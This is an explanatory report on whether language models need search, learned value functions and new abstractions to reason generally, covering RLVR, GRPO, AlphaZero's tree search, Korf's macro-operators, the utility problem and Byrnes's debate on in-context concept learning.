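# Combining language models with search and learned value functions, and the problem of learning new abstractions

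## Background: next-token training, search, value functions and abstractions

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Some AI research combines these models with search, the systematic exploration of alternative steps, and a value function, a learned estimate of how likely a partial solution is to lead to success. This approach comes from game-playing programs, especially DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself.

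Researchers disagree about how much of that pattern language models need. Some argue that a model trained to predict text cannot reason generally without search, a value function and a way to form new concepts while it searches. Others say that reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of its own attempts, already leads language models to do all of this in the text they write before answering.

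### Next-token training

Developers start from existing text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x₁, x₂, … the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

with one term for every position t. The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that did in fact come next. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. After each batch of text, gradient descent shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

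Learning anything that makes the next token easier to predict lowers the loss, so the network picks up spelling, grammar, facts, genre conventions and the usual order of steps in a piece of algebra. It can learn many procedures from text alone. But the loss measures agreement with the text, so if most pages on a topic repeat the same mistaken step, predicting that step gives a lower loss than predicting the correct one. Published text also tends to show finished work. A textbook proof, for example, rarely includes the failed attempts that came before it.

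To produce an answer, the model draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The text it writes before the final answer is its chain of thought. The model cannot erase a token once it is drawn, but it can write that an earlier line was wrong and start again from there.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A model trained to predict text depends on what people happened to write. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduces this dependence. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the method to Lambert and colleagues (2024) and calls it the dominant approach for training reasoning models after text prediction.

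The check has to be automatic. For code, a program can run tests. For mathematics, it can extract the final number and compare it with the known answer. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the optional last training stage of nanochat, an open-source language-model project, does this on a set of school-level word problems. The simplest reward, used in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

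Write x for the prompt, y for a complete response and r(x, y) for its reward. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) over prompts and over the responses that the model itself draws. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of the weights that RLVR produces, gives the standard update, which moves the weights along

(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more probable, and b is a baseline, a reference level of reward that reduces the noise in the estimate. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and gets two right. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, each correct attempt gets a multiplier of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so training makes the two correct responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. A common variant, GRPO, normalises the rewards within a group of attempts at the same problem, which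 favours attempts that beat the group's average, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

If all eight attempts fail, every multiplier is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a critical weakness of the method. Basic RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

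Researchers disagree about what the model gains beyond a higher success rate. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* claims that a verifiable reward pushes a model toward "genuine procedural understanding". The reward alone can't guarantee that, because a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns the same reward of 1 as a sound one.

### Policy, value function and tree search

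Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states and actions. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token, although researchers may also treat a whole sentence or answer as one action.

A policy is the part of a system that proposes actions, with a probability for each. A language model is already a policy. A value function estimates the outcome from a given state. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of +0.4 in a game without draws means a 70 percent chance of winning, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Unlike the checker in RLVR, which scores an attempt after it is over, a value function evaluates an attempt that is still unfinished.

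Tree search explores alternative sequences of actions as branches. The root is the current state, and each action leads to a new state that branches again. Exhaustive search is infeasible in any interesting game. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, separates the difficulty into the tree's breadth and depth. Go has up to 361 possible moves per turn, and a full game can last 300 turns. A policy reduces the breadth by steering the search to a few plausible moves, and a value function reduces the depth by letting the search stop mid-game and use its estimate instead of searching the hundreds of moves that remain.

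### One round of AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero uses one neural network that takes a board position s and returns a pair (p, v). Here p holds a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. For every move in the tree, the program records how many times the search has taken the move, the average value of the positions that followed, and the probability that the network initially gave the move. Each round of the search has four steps.

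*Select.* Starting at the root, the program picks the move that scores highest under a rule based on the record. It then does the same for the opponent's reply, and so on down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.

*Expand.* It adds that position's legal moves to the tree. Each move starts with a visit count of zero and the probability the network gave it.

*Evaluate.* The same pass through the network gives v for the new position. Earlier Go programs played the game out from this position with fast, crude moves and recorded the winner. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and used only v.

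The program then passes the value v back along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value to include v. Because what is good for one player is bad for the other, values at alternating levels of the tree are measured from opposite players' points of view. Brunskill (2026) notes in *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning that the tree thereby imitates a minimax search, in which each player picks the move that is best for itself.

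AlphaGo Zero repeated the cycle 1,600 times per move during self-play, in roughly 0.4 seconds. The program then picks a move with probability proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the move's visit count and τ, the temperature, controls how much variety to allow. At τ = 1, a move with half of the visits is played with probability 1/2. As τ approaches zero, the program plays the most visited move. Visit counts are safer to use than average scores because a move can have a high average after two lucky visits, but it collects hundreds of visits only if its score stays high.

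The resulting search is very selective. In the later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion conventional program, examined 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of their 1,000 games.

### The selection rule

The score that decides which move to follow is

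score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that the search has found after this move. P is the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. N is the total number of visits to the moves available in this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to Q.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives high probability and which the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move raises its n and shrinks its bonus. Visits to other moves raise N and slowly enlarge the bonus, so the search eventually returns even to an unpromising move.

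Take c = 1 and a position with three moves and 16 visits so far, which makes √N equal to 4.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score | Score after A returns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

For A, the bonus is 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 and the score is 0.70. B scores 0.64 and C scores 0.50, so the search follows A. Suppose this visit leads to a lost position and returns a value of −1. A's average falls from 0.5 to (11 × 0.5 − 1) / 12 = 0.375. Its count is now 12 and N is 17, so its score drops to about 0.57. The larger N raises B's score to about 0.65, so the search chooses B next.

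One bad result changed the order because A had only 11 visits. After 400 visits with an average of 0.5, the same −1 would have lowered the average by less than 0.004. The estimates become stable as the search continues if it keeps returning to the same moves, which seldom happens with open-ended language.

In practice c is not quite constant. In MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the visits. Over the 800 rounds per move that both systems use in board games, it rises only to about 1.29.

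During training, AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the search tree, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search would sometimes try moves with very low policy probabilities.

### The training loop

This kind of search needs a decent network, but AlphaZero starts with random weights. It reaches expert play by repeatedly training the network on the results of its searches.

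The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search at every move. For each position it stores the board s, the proportions π in which the search divided its visits among the moves, and, once the game is over, the result z from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the value function to predict the result. The second, summed over the moves a, trains the policy to imitate the search.

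In the example above, the policy proposed probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C. If the search runs for 800 rounds and ends with 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C, the policy's target becomes 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term of the loss drops from 1.09 to 0.75 if the network learns to output exactly this target. If the network valued the position at 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, compared with 0.36 if the player had won. A single result is a noisy estimate of the value of a mid-game position, but the errors average out over many thousands of games.

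The updated network gives the next search better proposals and better estimates, so the search finds better moves, which become the new targets. The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues calls the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason. The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days.

Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that search improves on the raw policy only when the value estimates are sound. If they are wrong at the leaves, the errors pass up the tree and can make the search's choice worse than the policy's first guess. Early in training, the useful information comes from the ends of games, where the winner is nearly settled. Accurate values then spread back toward the middle of the game, where positions are hardest to judge. The whole process depends on the rules of the game, which determine exactly which position follows each move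 and who has won.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned a great deal by imitating search, but the program still played much better when it searched. Silver and colleagues measured the larger version's network at 3,055 Elo without any lookahead and the full program at 5,185. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. The network alone was thus almost level with AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion and was rated 3,144, but it was more than 2,000 points below the full program.

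The loop also gives much denser feedback than RLVR. A Go game of 300 moves yields 300 separate targets for the policy, even if the player lost, because the search at each move proposes an improvement to that move. In RLVR, the multiplier r − b applies to the whole response, and a chain of thought may contain many thousands of tokens, only a few of which affected the result. Jang gives the example of two evenly matched players who play 100 games of 300 moves, where one wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move. A learner that imitates every move of the winning games gets one informative example and thousands that teach it nothing new.

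### Abstractions

An abstraction is a reusable unit that stands for many particular cases or steps. It can take several forms.

A feature of a state is one kind of abstraction. A Go player who sees that a group of stones is safe from capture has reduced thousands of different arrangements to a single fact, which helps the player evaluate positions they have never seen. A subroutine is another kind. A programmer who has written a function that sorts a list can call it by name without remembering its inner steps. A skill that spans many steps is also an abstraction. Opening a door, for example, involves hundreds of small movements and ends when the door is open. Reinforcement learning formalizes such skills as options.

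These units help search in two ways. A feature alters the estimates, so the search explores different branches. A subroutine or a skill adds a new action, which can greatly shrink the tree. Suppose a programming language has ten basic instructions, and the solution to a problem is the same four-instruction fragment repeated three times. There are 10¹² programs of twelve instructions. Once the fragment has a name, the solution is three calls long in a language of eleven instructions, so there are only 11³ = 1,331 candidates. But something first has to discover the fragment and recognise that it is worth naming.

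AlphaGo Zero acquired Go concepts during training, and when it acquired them matters as much as whether it did. After three hours it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of influence, territory and the life and death of groups. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons, appeared only late in training. Silver and colleagues infer these concepts largely from the games, so the findings show how the program played but not what form the concepts take inside the network.

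All of that happened through changes to the weights over days of self-play, but the weights stay fixed within a single game. The search adds visit counts and averages, each for one move in one position. If the same tactical idea appears in two branches of the tree, what the search learned about it in one does not carry over to the other. The larger AlphaGo Zero did have a transposition table, a standard device that shares results when different move orders lead to the same position, but it does not share results between positions that are only similar. The set of actions also stays fixed, so the search has to play out a ladder one stone at a time and cannot choose it as a single move.

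After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the search tree below the move it played and discarded the rest. The version Jang describes on the Dwarkesh Podcast discards the whole tree and keeps only the visit proportions as a training target.

Three conditions define the difference: a system forms new units while it works on a problem, keeps them, and then proposes different steps or values its options differently because of them. AlphaGo Zero comes close to meeting all three over a whole training run, at least for features, but not over a single game. A human player who meets an unfamiliar trap at move 40 can work out the idea behind it, watch for it at move 60 and set it for someone else the next day. AlphaGo Zero may well avoid the trap at move 40 by searching, but the idea can enter its network only through further training.

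## The argument that general reasoning needs a new architecture

Some researchers expect language models to hit the same limit that AlphaZero has within a single game, because the models' weights normally stay fixed after training. Their argument has five steps.

1. A problem unlike anything in the training data comes with no known procedure, so solving it takes search.
2. The number of possible sequences of basic steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution.
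3. People escape this growth by forming new concepts that shrink the problem.
4. A model with fixed weights has a fixed stock of concepts, so it cannot do the same.
5. General reasoning therefore needs something that language models lack.

The exponential growth of the search follows from arithmetic. The argument also makes two empirical claims, that unfamiliar problems need search and that people reduce the search by forming new concepts. It is unclear how often problems are unfamiliar enough for these claims to apply. The most disputed claim is that a model with fixed weights can't learn new concepts, because a model can also pick up ideas from the text it is given. Even if it can't learn the concepts it needs this way, it might need more training rather than a new architecture.

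Researchers who think general reasoning needs a new architecture reach that conclusion in different ways and disagree about what to add. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Both are quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. LeCun favours a learned world model, François Chollet a search over programs, and Richard Sutton and David Silver an agent that learns from its own experience. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, so the case for a new architecture rests mainly on reasoning about what language models can and cannot do.

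### What a new unit saves and what it costs

In the earlier example, a search with ten choices at each of twelve steps has 10¹² possible sequences. A program that tests a million sequences a second needs about twelve days to try them all. With twenty steps, it would need about three million years. A computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time.

If the program then gains five extra units, each of which stands for four basic steps, it has 15 choices at every point. If some chain of three units solves the problem, there are only 15³ = 3,375 sequences of that length to try. If none of the units helps and the program still searches twelve choices deep, there are 15¹², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which is about 130 times as many as before it learned the units.

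A program can avoid most of this loss by trying all the three-choice sequences first and going back to the ten basic steps if those fail, which adds 3,375 attempts to 10¹². But this works only while the library is small. A program with 9,990 learned units has 10,000 choices, so it has 10¹² three-choice sequences, as many as the original problem had. A system that keeps learning needs a policy that picks out the units likely to matter for the current problem. If the policy narrows 10,000 choices to 20, 8,000 sequences are left.

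Chess illustrates how people narrow the search. A player attacking the enemy king may notice that every check fails because the defending queen can come back and block it. The player then looks for a check that also cuts off the queen. Perhaps only one move fits, so the player can dismiss dozens of branches without examining them.

A small search is a sign of good concepts, but the player may have learned them years before the game rather than at the board. Strong players already know to look for ways of cutting a defender's line, and AlphaZero could search a thousandth as much as Stockfish because of what it had learned in training.

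### Macro-operators and Rubik's Cube

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) gives a clear case of programs succeeding because of the new units they learned. These units were macro-operators, sequences of basic moves that a program treats as a single move. Korf's main example was Rubik's Cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states. He calculated that a blind search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average.

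Korf also checked whether an estimate of the distance to the solution could guide the search. He took the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, and computed the true distance of each state from the solved cube. The average was 8.76 moves. He tried four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces already in the right place and orientation. For almost every value of every score, the states with that value had an average distance within 10 percent of the overall average. The states that looked closest to solved were farther away than average. Each score was a handwritten value function, and none of them could guide the search.

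The cube is hard because putting one piece in place usually means moving others that are already right. Each of Korf's macros disturbs the solved pieces, then puts them back and leaves one more piece solved. His program stores the macros in a table with a column for each part of the puzzle, and each column has a macro for every state that part might be in. To solve a scrambled cube, the program applies one macro from each column in order. A puzzle with n parts that can each take k values has kⁿ states, but the table needs only about k × n macros. For example, a puzzle with ten parts that can each take ten values has ten billion states but needs only about a hundred macros.

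The program finds all the macros in a single search outward from the solved state. Korf showed that this takes about as long as solving one scrambled puzzle by ordinary search with the same subgoals, so learning the macros saves time after very few puzzles. On the full cube, the solutions averaged 86 moves, compared with 125 for ten people in an informal survey.

This strongly supports the claim that new units can make an impossible search easy. The program learned the macros, but Korf chose how to describe the puzzle and divide it into parts, and the macros depended on that choice. The method requires that a move's effect on each part depend only on that part and the parts solved before it. In the Eight Puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle, this holds if the description lists where each tile is, but not if it lists which tile each square holds.

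### The utility problem

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed the cognitive architecture Soar in the same decade. Soar formed new units across many kinds of task. When it had no rule for choosing its next step, it set up a subgoal and searched for an answer. It then stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk. When a similar situation came up, the chunk supplied the answer and Soar skipped the search.

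Learning of this sort can make a program slower. According to Holder (1990), Steven Minton found in 1985 that a learning system called Morris performed worse as it accumulated rules. Minton named this the utility problem and later studied it in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned control rules for deciding which options to prefer and which to drop during a search.

The extra cost did not come from extra branches, as it did in the arithmetic above. Control rules remove branches, but the program has to check all its rules at every state to see which ones apply. Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when this stops being worthwhile, using a simplified model of programs like Soar and PRODIGY. Let C be the number of states the program visits without learned rules and C′ the number it visits with them.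 Let A be the cost of looking up the available actions at one state, and R the cost of checking the rules there. Learning slows the program down when

(C − C′) × A < C′ × R

The left side is the computation the program avoids by visiting fewer states, and the right side is the computation it uses to check rules at the states it still visits. Suppose the rules cut a search from 1,000 states to 100 and A is 1. The program avoids 900 units of computation, so the rules reduce the total only if checking them takes less than 9 units per state. If each rule takes 0.01 units to check, checking 900 rules at each state takes as much computation as the rules avoid.

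Rules can save only a limited amount of work, since even with perfect rules the program must still carry out the steps of the solution. But if it tests its rules one by one, the work of checking them grows without limit as it learns more. Francis and Ram found that a program can tolerate far more learning if it looks up a similar past solution once and then adapts it. In the example above, that single lookup could take up to 900 units of work before it outweighed the savings.

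Minton's remedy followed a principle stated by Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, that a piece of control knowledge must save more effort in total than is spent testing whether it applies. PRODIGY therefore estimated both amounts for each rule as it worked and discarded the rules that did not save enough. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, which assesses Minton's book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept about a fifth of the rules and became two to three times faster on block-stacking, robot-planning and scheduling problems. That speedup is useful, but it should have grown exponentially with the size of the problem if the rules had narrowed the search at every step. Zito-Wolf could not find clear evidence of such growth in Minton's data. The method also did not suit every problem. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*,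 concluded that it depended on explanations that are not recursive, meaning that they do not refer back to themselves.

Neural networks avoid part of the problem. A network of a given size does the same amount of computation on a position however many features it has learned, so storing another feature in its weights adds no computation. Notes and saved programs are more like PRODIGY's rules because the system has to find the relevant ones each time, and every line of notes in a language model's prompt adds computation.

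These older programs were also limited in what they could learn. Zito-Wolf points out that macros, chunks and PRODIGY's rules only restate knowledge the program already has in some form. Korf's macros, for example, all follow from the rules of the cube. Restating knowledge can still make a decisive difference in practice, as the 700,000 years show. But a program that learns this way can't make a generalization that its existing knowledge doesn't imply, and it can't invent a new way of describing the world. Zito-Wolf's example is a program that knows when one block is directly on top of another but needs the broader idea of "above".

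### Three conditions for learning new abstractions

This report uses the three conditions (a system forms a new unit while it works, keeps it, and then proposes or values steps differently because of it) to compare the systems in this debate. None of the researchers named here proposed these conditions. Soar's chunks meet all three, and so do Korf's macros, because his program searches for a macro when the solver first needs it and then keeps it in the table. Computers have thus met the conditions since the 1980s, at least in small worlds that people had described for them. Meeting them is not enough for general reasoning, which also depends on what sort of units a system can form and how widely it can use them.

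Whether a language model meets the conditions depends on the period considered. A model that proves a lemma in its chain of thought and uses it two pages later meets them within that attempt. When the attempt ends, the lemma is lost unless the model saved it somewhere. If the saved lemma never affects a later attempt, the model still fails the last condition.

### Whether fixed weights rule out new concepts

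Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a model can acquire a deep new concept from text alone. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His models for the second are AlphaZero over a million games of self-play and a person over twenty years in a career. No system of notes, he argues, would let a 15-year-old skip the years it takes to become a world expert at 35. Likewise, "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5". (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.)

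Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about the Atari game Breakout. One network learns to play from scratch by reinforcement learning. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is trained on a million rounds of this to predict the first network's moves. Its weights are then fixed. Byrnes says the transformer would not go on improving as the first network would, or discover strategies absent from its training data, even with every past move in its context. The first network improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes input. He accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates, and that future models might match what people can work out in a minute, but he doesn't think this extends to what people can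 work out in months of study.

In another of his thought experiments, which bears more directly on language models, developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, train the model, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because nearly every sentence in them connects several ideas that were absent from its training. A human student has the same trouble on the first day, but after a few weeks the sentences start to make sense because the student's brain has changed. The model's weights do not change as it reads, so it is no better prepared for later pages, or for its own notes, than it was for the first page.

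The technical reason is that a transformer processes each token in a fixed sequence of layers. When layer 5 processes a new token, it can use what layer 4 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 40 computed. Suppose that making sense of one unfamiliar idea takes ten layers. A network with 100 layers could then make sense of a chain of at most ten such ideas in one pass, where each idea depends on the one before. Advanced mathematics involves long chains of this kind. For example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices.

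Chain of thought loosens the restriction, because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a computation up to L × T steps deep. But results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only through these tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can convey at most about 17 bits.

A critic in the discussion under Byrnes's post thinks this channel may be enough. A model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to how it reads. On later passes, its early layers would quickly pick up the concept from that explanation, and the stored activations would take the place of updated weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing explanations that help it, and for trying another when one fails. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement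 learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

Byrnes replies that the model's explanation is just another textbook page. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra.

That claim seems too strong for notes in general. Good notation often lets people use an idea without working it out again. Someone who knows that a determinant of zero means a matrix has no inverse can apply the rule without recalling how to compute a determinant, and a model could presumably use such a rule from its prompt. But Byrnes asks for a model that can extend a field. To do that, it has to see how the field's ideas relate to one another, including in ways that nobody has written down, and a list of rules may not be enough.

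Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and he offers indirect evidence instead. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that people who do very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models tend to fail in private codebases full of unusual, interconnected parts. One would expect all of this if models could not form new concepts from context, but also if they could do so only slowly and unreliably, in which case better training might help.

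### From new concepts to a new architecture

Even if Byrnes is right that deep concepts have to get into the weights, that wouldn't mean language models need a new architecture, in the sense of a new network design. Training changed the weights of AlphaZero's network but not its layout. A language model could in principle learn in a similar way, by attempting problems and training on what works. That would be a major change to the system, but the network design could stay the same.

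Byrnes's conclusion is narrower than the five-step argument. He warns against taking his post to mean that language models "can't possibly scale to superintelligence". When a commenter suggested that a model might learn something in context and then train it into its weights, he answered that such a system might or might not exist and that the question was outside the scope of his post. If it did exist, he added, the learning would come from the program that runs the updates, not from imitation.

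In the same discussion, Byrnes also predicted that a closed group of language models will never come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. A commenter asked why not, and pointed to a recent mathematical system that seemed to work much as human mathematicians do. Byrnes objected that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while people made mathematical progress for centuries without one. He declined to argue about the prediction itself and wrote "Time will tell!" Without that prediction, his case shows at most that the weights must keep changing.

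Faster ways of changing weights already exist. Another commenter cites Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains one network to quickly produce a small set of weight changes for a language model that would usually require a long training run. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of learning he has in mind. Caution is reasonable, because storing a document's contents is easier than forming a concept the document lacks. But if new concepts can be formed another way, such as through long search, a method like this might be able to store them.

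A model may also need new concepts less often than the argument assumes. Byrnes suggests that someone who had read two billion lines of code could combine familiar ideas to do programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours, without learning anything new. He offers this to explain how models can do so well without real learning, but it also weakens the case for changing them. A stock of 10,000 concepts gives 10¹² ordered combinations of three, many of which may be useful. The critic who defended chain of thought similarly suggests that the existing concepts in AI research may be rich enough to support much more progress.

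People sometimes need a concept that they can't build by combining old ones, and the argument for a new architecture is most plausible in those cases. To establish it, someone would have to find a concept that people can form but that a language model of the usual design cannot learn from text, its own attempts or further training. The linear algebra experiment would test only whether the model can learn such a concept from text.

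## The view that language models trained by reinforcement learning are enough

Researchers who hold this view accept that hard problems need search, but they think a language model can carry it out in its chain of thought, without a separate search program. The model proposes a step, works out the consequences and tests the result. If the step fails, the model writes that it has reached a dead end and returns to an earlier point. A language model is already a policy, and a remark such as "this is getting too complicated" serves as a rough value estimate.

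Searching in text also lets a model apply an idea that works in one branch to a similar one, which AlphaZero's search does not. A chain of thought is a single text, and the model can draw on all of it at every step. If a proof attempt fails because some function isn't continuous, the model can use that fact when it considers other attempts that need continuity. The model can also learn how to search, including when to go deeper, when to give up and how long to spend on a problem, whereas AlphaZero chooses which move to examine next using a formula that people wrote.

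### Learning to search from written-out searches

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn to search from text alone. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target. In one of their examples, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. A solution is 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

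The researchers wrote twelve simple search programs. Some went through the options level by level, and others followed one line to its end before backing up. Each used one of two rough estimates of how close a set of numbers was to the target. The researchers ran these programs on 500,000 problems and recorded the searches as text, including dead ends. Only about 57 percent of the searches reached a solution. They trained a small language model, with 250 million weights, to predict these records token by token. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions without dead ends.

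The model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent of new problems, compared with 25.73 percent for the model trained on solutions. It did so even though its training data contained far fewer correct answers. A model trained only on finished solutions has to get the first step right, and it has no examples of what to do after a bad one.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model on its own results in two ways. STaR samples many attempts, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. After three rounds, the model solved another 5 percent of the test problems. With APA, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network as a value function during training, the gain was about 6 percent. The methods differ in other ways too, but the small gap is no evidence that the value function was essential.

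The improved models also solved about 36 percent of a set of training problems whose recorded searches had failed. That may only mean that another of the twelve programs would have suited those problems better. More impressively, they solved about 4 percent of the problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. The model trained with APA also searched less like any of the twelve programs than it had before that training. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed how the model searched, but the experiment doesn't show that the model formed any new reusable unit.

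Countdown is tiny compared with the problems in the previous section. With four numbers there are 24 possible first steps, then 12, then 4, which makes 1,152 sequences, and an ordinary program could try them all in an instant. A fifth number multiplies this by 40, and the written searches can then reach 60,000 tokens. Writing a search down doesn't stop this growth, so the model still needs good judgement about what to try. Gandhi and colleagues expected search programs outside the model to be more efficient in the short term, but thought learned search might do better later because it is more flexible.

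Their method also needs programs that can produce the first searches, and most problems have no such program. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) starts from the model's own failed searches. Its method inserts the next correct step where a search went wrong, deletes what followed and lets the model continue from there. The resulting text contains a correct solution but still resembles the model's own way of searching. This requires known solutions, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check the final answer.

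### Group relative policy optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. The method starts from the multiplier described earlier, an answer's reward minus the average for a group of answers to the same question, and divides it by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

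advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

Every token of the correct response receives +1.73, even if 2,000 of them were a false start. This is crude, but it lets the model explore, because a wrong turn is not penalized if the final answer is right.

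Some of the noise cancels. If all four answers open with the same sentence, the updates for that sentence add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Differences between right and wrong answers remain, but it takes many samples to tell which of them mattered. Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the update for an answer of T tokens is a sum of T terms, and its variance includes a covariance for each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs of terms. In the worst case, doubling the length of an answer quadruples the variance. Separate rewards for each token would reduce the noise, because a token would then get credit only for rewards that came after it, but Jang says this is hard in practice because there is no great way to score single tokens.

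Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If only one is right, as can happen on a hard problem, its advantage is about +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so the single success has a large effect. The signs reverse when fifteen are right, with +0.26 for each right answer and −3.87 for the one failure.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change on one batch of answers. Training computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it. An answer with a positive advantage stops affecting the weights once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, a good answer stops contributing when it has become 20 percent more likely. DeepSeek added a small penalty for drifting from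 a reference copy of the model but replaced the copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network as a value function to predict the final reward from the text so far. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't use a value network and instead compares each answer with the others in its group. DeepSeek argues that the final reward is especially hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Unlike a chess player who has lost a queen, a model can correct a mistake such as a wrong equation in one line.

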